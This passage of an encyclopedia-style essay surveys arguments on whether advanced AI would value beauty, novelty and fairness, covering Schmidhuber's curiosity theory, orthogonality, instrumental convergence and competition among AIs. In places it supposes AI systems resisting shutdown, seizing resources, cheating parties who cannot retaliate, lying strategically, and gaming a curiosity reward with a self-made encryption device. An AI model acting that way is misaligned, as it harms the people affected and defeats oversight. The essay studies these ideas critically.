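# Whether advanced AI would come to value beauty, novelty and fairness

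## What it would mean for AI to share these values

Whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would come to value beauty, novelty and fairness is a question in the philosophy of AI and in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm. It arises because all three seem useful to people. Mathematicians rely on a sense of beauty to decide which ideas to pursue. Curiosity leads people to facts they didn't know they needed, and people who deal fairly keep partners they would lose by cheating. Some writers conclude that intelligent machines, which will face many of the same problems, will come to value these things too.

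The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who works on what he calls artificial curiosity, said in an interview that machines smarter than people will be "super interested" in human beings as long as the machines do not understand life and civilisation (*AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, The Hindu, 2017). The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in his talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren, 2026), describes play and curiosity as simple drives to explore, which any learner that improves by trial and reward needs in some form. He adds that competition among many AIs would favour cooperation and the punishment of cheats, and so perhaps values like ours.

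The fullest list of such arguments comes from two opponents, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The list includes the arguments that a mind that never explores gets stuck in ruts, that a sense of beauty leads mathematicians to discoveries, that musical taste helps people coordinate and remember, and that an AI that lied and cheated would miss out on trade. The list calls for some caution because opponents wrote it, but Beren makes the points about exploration and cooperation in much the same way.

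Nobody knows how to write down human values completely enough to build them into a machine. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of buying a product, where sustainability, safety, beauty, price and bulk all matter but no formula gives their weights. He adds that people use most of their criteria without noticing. Developers could skip this problem if differently built minds arrived at good values by themselves. The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, calls this "natural alignment", in which an AI comes to share human morality even though its designers failed to put it there. Yudkowsky and Soares say they usually hear this hope given as a reason to rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If the hope is false, people who rely on it will have dropped precautions they needed.

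### Wanting a thing for its own sake

An agent places final value on something when it wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value when it wants it only as a means to something else. For example, someone who visits galleries only to impress clients values art instrumentally, while someone who would go alone and tell nobody values it finally.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the distinction to survival in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Most people place some final value on staying alive. A machine could place none on it and still avoid destruction, because it could not finish its task if it were destroyed. The two would behave alike until survival stopped serving the machine's task. Bostrom's more worrying case is an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi, and for which promoting human welfare is currently the best way to get more digits. It would behave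 well until it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, and then it would do so. An AI that valued fairness only instrumentally would likewise be fair only while fairness served its other goals.

Instrumental reasons can, however, lead an agent to adopt a new final value. Bostrom describes an agent that misses good bargains because potential partners do not trust it. It might rewrite itself so that keeping its commitments becomes a final goal, and then let the partners inspect the result. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2009) credits a harsher variant to Carl Shulman. In this variant, an agent adds a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating harms it too, and deters others by showing them that it has done so. Both changes produce something close to a sense of fairness. But both work only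 if others can see the agent's goals, and an agent with no partners or rivals has no reason to make either.

### The job and the form

A second distinction is between what a trait does for a creature, or did for its ancestors, and the form the trait takes. For example, according to *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis*, a 2025 review of research on artificial sweeteners, people evolved a preference for sweetness because it signalled energy-rich foods such as fruit and honey when food was uncertain. The preference helped people find calories, but it takes the form of a liking for a taste, so a calorie-free sweetener can satisfy it without providing the calories.

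Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, explains such traits with a general account he takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, its sense of taste rejects a harmful choice that natural selection would otherwise have eliminated by killing the animal. Such signals are sometimes wrong, as when a sweet fruit is poisonous, but selection removes only the creatures whose signals mislead them systematically. Heylighen thinks that the human feeling for beauty and fairness also rests on biological instincts, so old that people cannot fully say where they got them.

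The biology of sweetness gives some support to each side of the question of how far a need determines the mechanism that meets it. *Sweet Taste Signaling*, a review of how animals detect sugar, describes sugar sensing as having entered the taste system independently in vertebrates and in invertebrates such as insects, so very different animals with the same need arrived at comparable mechanisms. But the body doesn't rely on taste alone. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, a review from October 2026, explains that signals from the gut after eating also affect how rewarding a food is, so two equally sweet drinks can have different effects on the brain.

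The opposing argument is that an AI's values are hard to predict. The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that someone who knew only that natural selection had produced humans would have found it very hard to foresee a liking for ice cream or the sweetener sucralose. The need for energy made some way of detecting sugar likely, but it did not make diet cola likely. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that curiosity is similarly hard to predict, since a mind could find things out by other means.

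### Three routes to convergence, and inheritance

Convergence, in this debate, is the arrival of differently built minds at the same value. Three processes could bring it about.

One is learning, in which a single mind acquires the value as it gets better at predicting the world and acting in it, and no other mind needs to be present. Beren's remark about exploration applies here, because a learner that never tries anything new cannot find out what it is missing.

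Competition can select for a value only in a population, where agents that have the value do better than agents that lack it and eventually replace them. In Beren's example, some individuals who are fighting each other form a group, which overpowers the loners and then needs ways to stop its own members from cheating. Sekatskaya compares the process to sharks and dolphins separately evolving streamlined bodies. She expects any social species to adopt a rule against killing members of its own group, since groups without one tend to die out.

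A mind might come to share these values through reflection, by thinking its goals through and concluding that some things are worth wanting. Sekatskaya compares this to mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial can all check the same proof. If moral truths are real in that way, she sees only "a decent chance" of agreement, because nobody has settled how to discover them and an agent that recognises an obligation can still ignore it. *What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 essay from Oxford University Press, describes a different route, in which every rational agent wants knowledge and a superintelligence that really understood the universe might find a purpose in it that changed its desires. The essay links the general idea that rational beings' desires converge to Immanuel Kant. A reader objected in the comments that Kant's central principle is purely formal and doesn't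 direct anyone toward a particular end. If the reader is right, Kantian reflection might still lead to something like fairness, but it is hard to see how it would lead to a love of beauty.

An AI inherits a value when it learns the value from human text or human approval, whether or not minds in general tend toward it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting billions of pages of human writing, and their developers then adjust them according to human ratings. Heylighen gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is", which a model will almost certainly complete with a word like "wrong" because that is how people usually finish it. He assumes that authors mostly write within conventional ethics, which is optimistic about text on the internet. Beren also expects language models to know human values well, because people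 have been writing them down for centuries.

A chatbot's praise of a sunset is evidence about its training text and almost none about what minds in general come to love. A value should also appear in systems never trained on human data if it is convergent, but not if it is only inherited. Sekatskaya calls this kind of inheritance "pattern absorption" and treats it as a starting point. An AI that can rewrite itself has to keep choosing to retain an inherited value, and she thinks it would do so only if it had come to regard the value as its own.

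### Intelligence, goals and means

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the main obstacle to the claim that every sufficiently intelligent mind must value beauty, novelty and fairness. The thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which an agent could use to pursue any goal, even counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In his view, objective moral truths would not refute the thesis, because a machine might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp them. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with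 essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Bostrom concludes that we cannot simply assume a superintelligence would have scientific curiosity or a taste for refined culture.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. It refutes the claim that advanced AI must come to value beauty, novelty and fairness, but not the claim that it usually will. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not make every combination of goal and intelligence easy to build. Heylighen objects that it does not apply to language models, which absorb knowledge and values together from the same text. He also argues that any mind that kept the two apart would be overwhelmed by possibilities, because a mind needs values to judge which facts deserve attention. That may well be so, but it shows only that a mind needs some values, since an agent that cared only about sand would also know what to attend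 to.

The companion idea, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls these shared tendencies drives and defines them as present "unless explicitly counteracted". His usual example is a robot that wants only to play chess. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could no longer play. It also has reasons to acquire computing power and energy, which would let it play more and better chess, and to protect its goals, because with different ones it might stop playing. Bostrom adds better technology and greater intelligence to the list of shared means. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines a goal as convergent if an agent with randomly generated final goals would more likely than not have reason to pursue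 it. He finds that power meets this standard to a degree, which other philosophers had doubted. But without knowing an agent's final goals, one often cannot say which of its options would give it more power, so the prediction is weak except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Beauty is on neither Omohundro's list nor Bostrom's. Bostrom expects most agents to want information, which gives them a reason to seek novelty, but only when they expect it to help them act better. A fact that will never change a decision is worth nothing to them. An agent also has a reason to be fair where a good reputation helps it. The drive to protect its goals makes an AI less likely to come to love these things later, since an agent that doesn't already love them has a standing reason not to start, apart from special cases like the bargainer that rewrites itself to win trust.

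### Four questions

People who ask whether AI would value beauty, novelty and fairness are often asking four questions at once. Would it act as if it valued them? Would it value them for their own sake? Would its idea of them resemble ours? Would it be good for people if AI had these values? The answers may differ, and each question needs different evidence.

The arguments that these values are useful apply most directly to behaviour. If exploring helps an AI achieve its goals, a capable AI will explore, and if cheats lose their partners, it will mostly deal honestly. Many kinds of internal process would produce this behaviour, including calculating what is useful without valuing novelty or fairness for their own sake.

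One would have to watch how the AI acts when beauty, novelty and fairness no longer benefit it to learn whether it cares about them for their own sake. Beren, who is hopeful about competition, regards moral rules as shortcuts for creatures that cannot work out every consequence. He concedes that machines with enough computing power to calculate exactly when to defect might cooperate all the time and still have no values in the sense moral philosophers mean.

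An AI could sincerely love something and still love the wrong thing by human standards. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that cares about symmetry, though not in a particularly human sense, and about code that uses memory elegantly. Whether that counts as a taste for beauty depends on how broadly one defines beauty. Beren's title refers only to "recognizable" values, which is a lower standard than human values.

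Even a close copy of human curiosity or fairness might do people little good. Schmidhuber expects his curious machines to become much more interested in one another in the long run and to leave for space, where there is more sunlight. He finds this reassuring, since people are smarter than frogs and there are still plenty of frogs, but he grants that humans have wiped out many species by accident. AIs could likewise be fair only to one another. Elon Musk's proposal that an AI bent on understanding the universe would preserve humanity because people are interesting depends on the AI's curiosity benefiting people, as well as on the earlier steps. The Oxford University Press essay raises the bleaker possibility that superintelligences carefully designed to be friendly might one day reason their way to the conclusion that human beings do not matter, which could leave people worse off than if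 they had never tried to make the machines friendly.

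## The argument that intelligence itself produces a taste for beauty and novelty

Jürgen Schmidhuber gives the most detailed argument that learning alone would give a mind a taste for beauty and novelty. An agent with future goals has to plan, and planning requires prediction. A short explanation of the past usually captures a regularity that will continue. Schmidhuber (2008) therefore argues in *Driven by Compression Progress* that "every intelligent system interested in achieving future goals" should be motivated to compress what it has observed.

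Compressing data means storing it in fewer bits (zeros and ones). Someone who had filmed a thousand falling apples could record the position of every apple in every frame. If they knew Newton's law of gravity, they could save a great deal of space by storing only the law, each apple's starting point and a few small deviations. Schmidhuber regards physics as largely this kind of compression. Einstein's general relativity saved more space because it accounts for observations that deviate from Newton's predictions.

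In Schmidhuber's theory, the more briefly an observer's current compressor can describe a thing, the more beautiful the observer finds it. (One sentence of the 2008 paper reverses this by making beauty proportional to the number of bits, but all his examples fit the version given here.) An observer who has seen many faces can store one typical face and encode each new face by how it differs. Faces that are symmetrical or close to the typical one need few bits, so the observer finds them beautiful. Schmidhuber adds that people see themselves in the mirror every day, which pulls their typical face toward their own and would explain why many prefer faces like theirs. Mathematicians find a proof beautiful when it is short in the formal language they use.

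Beauty in this sense does not hold attention for long, because a thing stays interesting only while the observer is still finding out what makes it simple. Interestingness is the rate at which the observer's description of the thing gets shorter, or −d*L*/d*t*, where *L* is the length of the description in bits. Schmidhuber calls it the first derivative of beauty, or the steepness of the learning curve.

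### An insight worth 200 kilobits

To build this into a machine, Schmidhuber has the agent store its whole history of observations and actions while a compressor keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Whenever the compressor improves, the agent receives an intrinsic reward:

reward = *C*(old compressor, history) − *C*(new compressor, history)

Here *C* is the number of bits a compressor needs to store the history. Suppose the compressor stores a 1,000-kilobit history in 600 kilobits. The agent then notices a regularity that lets the compressor store it in 400, so the reward is 600 − 400 = 200. If the agent goes over the same data again and notices nothing more, the reward is 400 − 400 = 0. The agent now finds the history more beautiful than before because it takes fewer bits to store, but also boring because it gives no further reward.

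The old and new compressors have to encode the same history, so the agent gets no reward for watching noise. If it watches 1,000 kilobits of random static, which has no shorter description, both compressors need 1,000 more kilobits. The static therefore adds nothing to the difference between them, however long the agent watches. An agent sitting in a dark room also gets no reward, because it soon needs almost no bits to describe the darkness and has none left to save. Under this formula, the agent is bored by both fully known and purely random data, and it is rewarded for data with a regularity that it has not found yet but can find.

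Schmidhuber's first curious machines, in 1990, earned reward for prediction errors, on the assumption that a machine would learn wherever it was often wrong. But such a machine can get stuck watching television static, which it will never learn to predict. Researchers now call this the noisy TV problem. In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward from the size of the errors to the improvement in the predictions.

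The last component is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to repeat the kinds of action that brought it reward. The agent learns to seek out places where it expects its compressor to improve, much as a scientist chooses experiments. Schmidhuber reports that in his group's tests the extra reward could also speed up progress on tasks set from outside.

### Songs, jokes and science

Schmidhuber thinks the same drive explains why people make and enjoy art. A song heard ten times in a row becomes too predictable, while one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality seems arbitrary. The best song to hear next is unfamiliar enough to contain surprises but familiar enough for the listener to make sense of them quickly. He suggests that Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because most listeners cannot hear its more complicated structure, and that people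 who have studied its rules tend to like it more. Schmidhuber sees no need for the ideal ratio of expected to unexpected that earlier theorists looked for in works of art, since listeners differ in how much they can still learn from a work.

A joke combines familiar ideas so that the combination has a shorter description than the separate parts, because the listener suddenly sees something the ideas have in common. Schmidhuber also recalls learning to juggle three balls and noticing in the mirror that he grinned each time he improved. He thinks artists and scientists do much the same thing, except that scientists can state exactly which regularity they have found, while someone moved by a painting may feel the progress without being able to say what became simpler. He leaves out pleasures with other sources, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song that brings back a first kiss, although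 people call these beautiful too.

Schmidhuber presented the theory in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. A writer live-blogging the talk for The New Atlantis (2009) objected that much art does not simplify its subject. People who admire a Jackson Pollock painting may be responding to fractal patterns in it, but they enjoy the painting and not the simple equations behind it. Schmidhuber could reply that the pleasure comes from the viewer's progress, which a crowded canvas can produce as well as a caricature can. That reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, since nobody can measure how many bits a viewer's brain needs to encode a painting before and after looking. Schmidhuber did propose an experiment in 2008, in which volunteers would learn to predict sequences of events and rate their enjoyment as they went. If the theory is right, enjoyment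 should peak when their predictions are improving fastest.

### Guessing where progress will come from

The agent receives the reward only after it has learned something, which makes the reward hard to use for deciding what to learn about. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, therefore redefine interestingness as the progress an observer can expect from further effort. They treat learning as a search through increasingly complex explanations, during which the shortest known description of the data occasionally gets shorter. They then ask how likely it is to get shorter again, given the reductions so far.

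Their main result is that how recently the last drop occurred matters far more than its size. Under two standard assumptions about which data a learner is likely to meet, the chance of a further drop is roughly 2^−*s*, where *s* is the number of bits of complexity searched since the last one. Searching ten bits without a drop therefore cuts the chance about a thousandfold. The theorem covers running times that no physical computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, about 2.3 billion programs in one of them. In these systems too, the longer the search had gone without progress, the less progress remained on average.

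The value of a sense of what is interesting depends on the world its owner lives in. Under a third assumption, which favours data that a computer can produce quickly, expected future progress is close to zero in theory, though the experiments gave a milder result. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that weather, living things and some fractals are unusually rewarding to study because each discovery about them raises new puzzles. Minds in such a world would have similar reasons to keep exploring it.

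Herrmann and Schmidhuber are cautious about whether humans and AI would find the same things interesting. Some researchers use a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, because it has learned human judgments from text. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that what teaches a person something may teach a machine nothing, since the two know different things and learn in different ways. They say that human and artificial general intelligences may "perhaps" eventually share one idea of what is interesting.

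### The agent that makes its own puzzles

The best-known objection to the theory concerns what a very capable agent would do to maximize its reward. The earliest known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says he raised it with Schmidhuber in the question session after the 2009 talk. He told the story in a 2016 lecture, published as *AI Alignment* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in Arbital, the online encyclopedia of AI alignment that he also helped start, gives the date and a fuller version of the argument.

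Suppose the agent builds a device that picks a secret key, encrypts a long string of zeros with it, and sends out the result. Without the key, good encryption is indistinguishable from noise, so the agent needs 1,000 kilobits to store 1,000 kilobits of output. Then the device reveals the key, and the agent can replace the whole stream with the key and a short instruction to encrypt zeros. This saves almost 1,000 kilobits, about five times the reward for the insight in the earlier example. The device then picks a new key and starts again. Unlike static, this stream yields a reward every time, so an agent that learns where its rewards come from will keep going back to it rather than to art or science, which take more work for less reward.

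The trick exploits a feature that the theory needs. Schmidhuber points out that the digits of π look random to any simple statistical test, although a very short program produces them all. A learner who finds the program has made real compression progress, and Schmidhuber wants the reward to count it. An encrypted string of zeros is the same sort of object, except that somebody made it on purpose. People care that a law of gravity, unlike a discarded key, is useful for many other things, but the formula counts only the bits saved.

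Schmidhuber does not appear to have answered the objection in print. The 2008 paper, last revised in April 2009, predates the exchange, and the 2026 paper discusses noise at length but not regularities that an agent creates for itself. Schmidhuber's alternative measure penalizes computing time, but only by the logarithm of the running time. A trillion steps would add about 40 bits to the penalty, so the device would still earn a large reward. A designer could refuse to reward regularities that the agent has created, but that would also exclude the kind that composers and painters create, which Schmidhuber wants to reward. He describes making hundreds of failed attempts before he found a simple geometric scheme for drawing a pretty face. The 2026 idea that recent progress is the best guide to future progress would, if anything, draw the agent to the device, because the device would always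 have produced recent progress.

A more promising repair is to make curiosity one motive among several. Schmidhuber's equations already allow this, since they combine the curiosity reward with an external reward for doing a task. But if the two rewards are simply added and the curiosity reward has no upper limit, the reward from a device that hides and reveals patterns fast enough will outweigh everything else. People seem to have such a limit. They enjoy crosswords and detective novels, which hide a pattern and then reveal it, but most stop after a few and do something else.

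The objection is strongest against the hope that a drive for compression progress would by itself make a powerful AI do science and make art. It is weaker against the theory as an account of human taste, because nobody can build the device and feel its full reward. A weak AI might also behave as Schmidhuber expects, for the same reason. Yudkowsky's broader point is that people imagining what would maximise a goal tend to think of options they already like, while a capable AI searches all its options.

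### A built-in drive or a universal value?

Even if someone repaired the formula, it would not follow that every intelligent agent loves novelty. Schmidhuber's paper discusses a universal problem solver, an idealised program that would eventually learn to handle almost any task. If curiosity helped, such a program would discover that by itself and be curious when it was useful. Its curiosity would be instrumental, in the previous section's terms. Schmidhuber favours a dedicated reward for a practical reason. Real agents have limited computing power and rarely get feedback from outside, so curiosity "should be prewired" to spare them from learning its value from scratch. He also sets aside the possibility that curiosity might harm the agent.

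Schmidhuber's argument is a good one for people who design learners. An agent built on his plan would seek compression progress for its own sake, which is as close to a final value as a reward can make it. An agent built differently would not have this value, and he gives no reason why it would acquire it later. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) opens with the claim that intelligent agents "function or should function" this way, which leaves open whether he is describing minds or recommending a design.

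Yudkowsky describes Schmidhuber as offering the one true goal for AI, and Arbital gives much the same account, but Schmidhuber's remarks elsewhere sound different. XiXiDu (2011), in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, asked him whether researchers should learn to make AI provably friendly before building general AI. Schmidhuber replied with a passage from one of his papers, in which he expects people to give self-improving AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones. Physics and the supply of resources would decide which AIs multiplied, and the survivors would define in hindsight which values were "good". This suggests he does not expect every intelligent machine to end up loving beauty.

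The drive also depends on limits. An ideal compressor that always had the shortest description of its history would never improve, so its reward would always be zero. Schmidhuber says his theory concerns observers with limited computing power. Real machines will always have some limits, so this does not rule out curious superintelligences. But an AI that learned much faster than people would tire of things much sooner, as Schmidhuber implied when he told The Hindu that intelligent machines would find humans interesting until they understood life.

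Schmidhuber writes that observers with the same drive will prefer different things if their senses and ways of learning differ, and that an artificial observer's computing power will influence what counts as good art for it. An AI could therefore follow his principle perfectly and still see beauty in patterns that everyone else finds boring or confusing.

### Why flowers please people as well as bees

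In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that some standards of beauty do not depend on the observer. He starts with flowers, which evolved to attract the insects that carry their pollen, while insects evolved to find the flowers that feed them. Within a single species, such as peafowl, an attractive signal can be almost arbitrary, because the same population inherits both the signal and the taste for it. A plant and an insect do not inherit a common code, and rival plants would gain by forging a successful signal. Deutsch reasons that a flower therefore needs a pattern that is hard to forge but that a very different creature can still recognise, and that the way to get one is to meet a standard of beauty that neither species invented.

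People took no part in this evolution, yet they find flowers beautiful. Deutsch thinks coincidence is a poor explanation, and that people and insects are responding to the same objective standard. He grants that much of what people find attractive is specific to their species, their culture or themselves, but he thinks there is also a universal kind of beauty, as objective as the laws of physics, which artists discover much as scientists discover those laws. He compares each person to a whole species, because each human mind holds so much knowledge that others lack. An artist who wants to reach strangers therefore faces a gap like the one between the flower and the bee. If he is right, an AI or an extraterrestrial could learn what makes a flower beautiful, just as it could learn what makes a theorem true.

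The rival explanation is that human and insect eyes do similar jobs. Both have to pick objects out of a cluttered background, and strong colours, sharp edges and regular outlines stand out against leaves to almost any eye. People also share some tastes with other animals, as one would expect if the senses shape taste. Schmidhuber's theory offers a related account that doesn't appeal to an objective standard, since anyone who can encode a reflection needs fewer bits to encode a symmetrical flower.

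Deutsch could answer that the agreement is still striking because bee eyes are very unlike human ones. Bees see ultraviolet light and see red poorly, and many flowers carry ultraviolet markings. But people cannot see these markings, so the markings cannot explain people's pleasure in flowers. The flowers that people admire most are also not a fair sample, because gardeners have spent centuries breeding roses and tulips to please people. Few people admire the small greenish flowers of ivy, which insects visit in great numbers.

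Some flowers that smell of rotting meat are a harder problem for Deutsch's argument. They successfully attract flies, but people find them disgusting. They exploit a taste that flies already had for places to lay their eggs. A plant can therefore signal to a very different animal without meeting any universal standard of beauty, and Deutsch needs a reason to think that pretty flowers work differently. His argument would be stronger if people judged signals between species more beautiful than signals within a species, after allowing for colour, contrast and symmetry, but flowers alone cannot show whether they do.

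Even if Deutsch is right that any mind could discover beauty, a mind that discovers a standard of beauty may not care about it. Bostrom's pi-calculating AI could learn which sonatas are beautiful and use that knowledge only to please people whose computers would help it calculate pi. Deutsch's own example allows for such an agent, because a bee may respond to a beautiful flower only as a way of finding nectar.

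## The argument that competition among many AIs produces fairness and related values

Fairness, unlike beauty or novelty, involves at least two parties, so the argument that AIs would come to value it starts with a population of AIs. Beren uses "AI polytheism" for a future with perhaps trillions of AIs, none of which can dominate the rest. Under "AI monotheism", one AI improves itself until it becomes a singleton, an agent so powerful that no coalition can check it, and its values could be anything its makers happened to give it. Beren expects many AIs, at least at first, because most activities have diminishing returns, which would make it hard to turn a lead in intelligence into total control.

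He is answering the blogger Scott Alexander, whose 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" describes what competition might do to such a population. AIs can copy themselves very quickly, so their numbers could grow until resources barely support them. An AI that spent anything on kindness or art would then lose ground to AIs that spent everything on growth, and eventually only those would be left.

### From plankton to justice

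Beren replies that ocean plankton already live like this. They compete for the same sunlight in much the same water, yet no super-plankton has displaced the others. Each species has limited energy, so being very good at one thing makes it worse at something else. When a species becomes common, selection also favors ways of countering it in all the others, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

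The plankton example shows that harsh competition can produce variety, but competing AIs could vary widely and all be ruthless. Beren grants that plankton presumably have no values. Humans are his better example, because they have values and also came out of harsh competition.

Beren's explanation is that groups beat loners only if they can stop their own members from cheating, and that human feelings evolved partly to help with this. Affection and friendship lead partners to help each other through bad times. Anger makes people punish cheats. Envy, which he defends, sets people against anyone who is becoming powerful enough to ignore everyone else. He also lists play and curiosity, but as drives to explore, and he does not list beauty. Societies then turn these feelings into ideas they can teach, such as duty, honour and justice, and each generation makes them more abstract, until philosophers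 arrive at theories like utilitarianism. Beren thinks a society of AIs might well invent similar things.

He supports this by pointing out that many other mammals show affection and curiosity. But mammals inherited much of their brain structure from common ancestors, so a dog's friendliness is weak evidence about minds with a different origin. The independent evolution of cooperation, which he also mentions, is better evidence, but it doesn't show that fairness would also evolve, since ants cooperate very well and, as far as anyone knows, have no sense of justice.

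*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on superintelligence, makes a much stronger claim than Beren does. It argues that cooperation is a "convergent attractor" in complex systems and that defection, or cheating one's partners, is the pathological exception. Beren thinks competition leads to values like ours only under six conditions, and he suspects that AIs might fail to meet several of them.

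### Power, trade, trust and talk

The argument depends most on agents having roughly equal power, so that a coalition can stop any one of them. Beren notes a big gap between being stronger than any single rival and being stronger than all rivals combined, and an AI in that gap still needs allies. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects one superintelligence to become strong enough to "crush and preempt all competition on Earth". In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* he predicts that such an AI would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever that was to its advantage. He thinks a single winner would have one advantage, preventing a worldwide race to the bottom on ruthlessness.

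Agents must also be able to gain from trade. People want many things at different times, so they usually have something to offer each other. An AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples have less to trade. A large difference in ability can also make theft more attractive than trade. The essay *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of an AI that can make 500 cat videos with the energy a person uses to make one. If the person makes 100 a day, the AI could use the same energy to make 50,000. The essay estimates that the AI would try to seize the energy even with one chance in 50,000 of success, unless it expected to lose more by trying. With reliable protection against theft, it would trade.

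The argument also requires that cheating be possible. Much of human morality exists to prevent deception, so agents that could not deceive one another would have little use for that part of it. Beren imagines AIs that read one another's code and thoughts as they occur. They might cooperate far better than people do but have no sense of honour, because none of them would ever be tempted to act dishonourably. He thinks this might be a good thing.

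Cooperation also depends on memory and reputation. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If they expect to meet again, honesty can be the better choice, because each can punish the other next time. AIs may be better able than people to sustain this cooperation. They could remember a betrayal from sixty years ago, and an AI that expects to last indefinitely has no final round in which to cheat safely.

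Communication is the condition AIs seem most certain to meet. AIs could send one another their internal states directly, without having to compress their thoughts into sentences as people do. They might communicate so well that it would be unclear where one agent ended and the next began, which would create other problems.

### When an agent can calculate

Beren's last condition is that agents cannot work out every consequence of their actions. His conclusion is more vulnerable on this condition than on any other except equal power, because he regards moral rules as shortcuts, and an agent that could do the full calculation would not need them.

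Suppose two traders each gain 3 from an honest deal. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains 5, but the partner never trusts them again, and both gain only 1 each time they meet afterwards. If *p* is the chance that they will meet again after each deal, honesty is worth 3/(1 − *p*) on average in total and cheating is worth 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cheating is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is below one half. Most people cannot estimate *p* for everyone they meet, so a trader who is always honest may do better than one who guesses, and their honesty also protects travellers who will never come back. A trader who knows *p* exactly will be honest with regular partners and cheat the travellers.

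The more accurately an agent can calculate, then, the less its fairness protects strangers, the weak and anyone else who cannot retaliate. An AI might still find that honesty was always in its interest, because someone might be watching or because it would eventually meet everyone again.

Critics of Beren's talk replied that even an AI that was not superintelligent could abandon the rules, because ordinary people often drop useful habits. Someone who has used the same appointment calendar for years will switch when a friend shows them a better one. An AI that had learned to be fair only because fairness was useful could drop it just as easily. Human friendship is more durable because evolution made people care about their friends directly, so they go on caring after the friendship stops being useful. Beren explains well why evolution would give such feelings to creatures that could not calculate.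 He does not show that AIs would care about fairness in this way rather than treat it as a useful habit.

### Goals that others can see

One reason for an AI to acquire a more durable kind of fairness is that others might be able to tell the difference. Omohundro's agent that adds a desire for revenge to deter attackers is the starting point for Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and a utility function is a complete statement of what an agent wants.)

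Suppose an AI promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has done so, it gains nothing by giving the reward, so Alice doesn't believe the promise and treats it badly. If the AI visibly rewrites itself to hate breaking its word, as Bostrom's bargainer does, Alice can trust it, and the AI does better even by its old goals. Acting trustworthy while keeping its old goals would not work, because Alice is responding to the goals themselves. Miller and colleagues conclude that an AI will usually make such a change only if it expects the change to serve its current goals, cares how others treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly observe.

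They think most AIs would meet the last requirement, because actions reveal goals. They also argue that reputation would matter less among AIs than among people. An AI that had cheated could win back trust by rewriting itself, so it would risk less by cheating. Refusing to rewrite itself would look suspicious, much as people would distrust a date who refused a spell that compelled honesty.

This argument conflicts with the strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. Among powerful rivals, an AI's intelligence affects what it wants, because a smarter AI understands bargaining better and so will change its goals differently from a less intelligent one. The argument is compatible with the weak version, which requires only that goals and intelligence levels can be combined this way in some environment,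 because an AI that can safely ignore everyone has no reason to change its goals. Bostrom's claim about which minds are possible needs only the weak version, and Miller and colleagues say that nothing in their analysis weakens the case that AI is dangerous.

Not all the goals an AI would adopt for these reasons are fair. In one of their examples, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would be desperately unhappy with less than $80 will probably get $80 if the other agent knows this. Two such agents would get nothing, which is a reason not to demand too much when everyone else does, but demands of $80 and $20 are as compatible as two demands of $50.

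Honesty doesn't always help an AI either. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows it is weak will destroy it, one who knows it is strong will leave, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. An AI that cannot lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and the AI loses the castle half the time. An AI known to lie leaves the attacker unsure, so it always loses some crops but keeps the castle.

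Miller and colleagues expect fiercer competition to change goals much more. If a slight disadvantage means death, each AI has to give up a little more of what it originally cared about in order to influence the others. They compare this to a starving city where Lord Voldemort offers to free from hunger the 70% of people who mutilate themselves the most, so everyone who wants to live has to go almost to the point of death. The surviving AIs might converge on nearly the same goals, but these would be whatever goals best helped them survive, which is hardly convergence on justice. This outcome is much closer to what Alexander fears than to what Beren hopes for.

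### Copies and mergers

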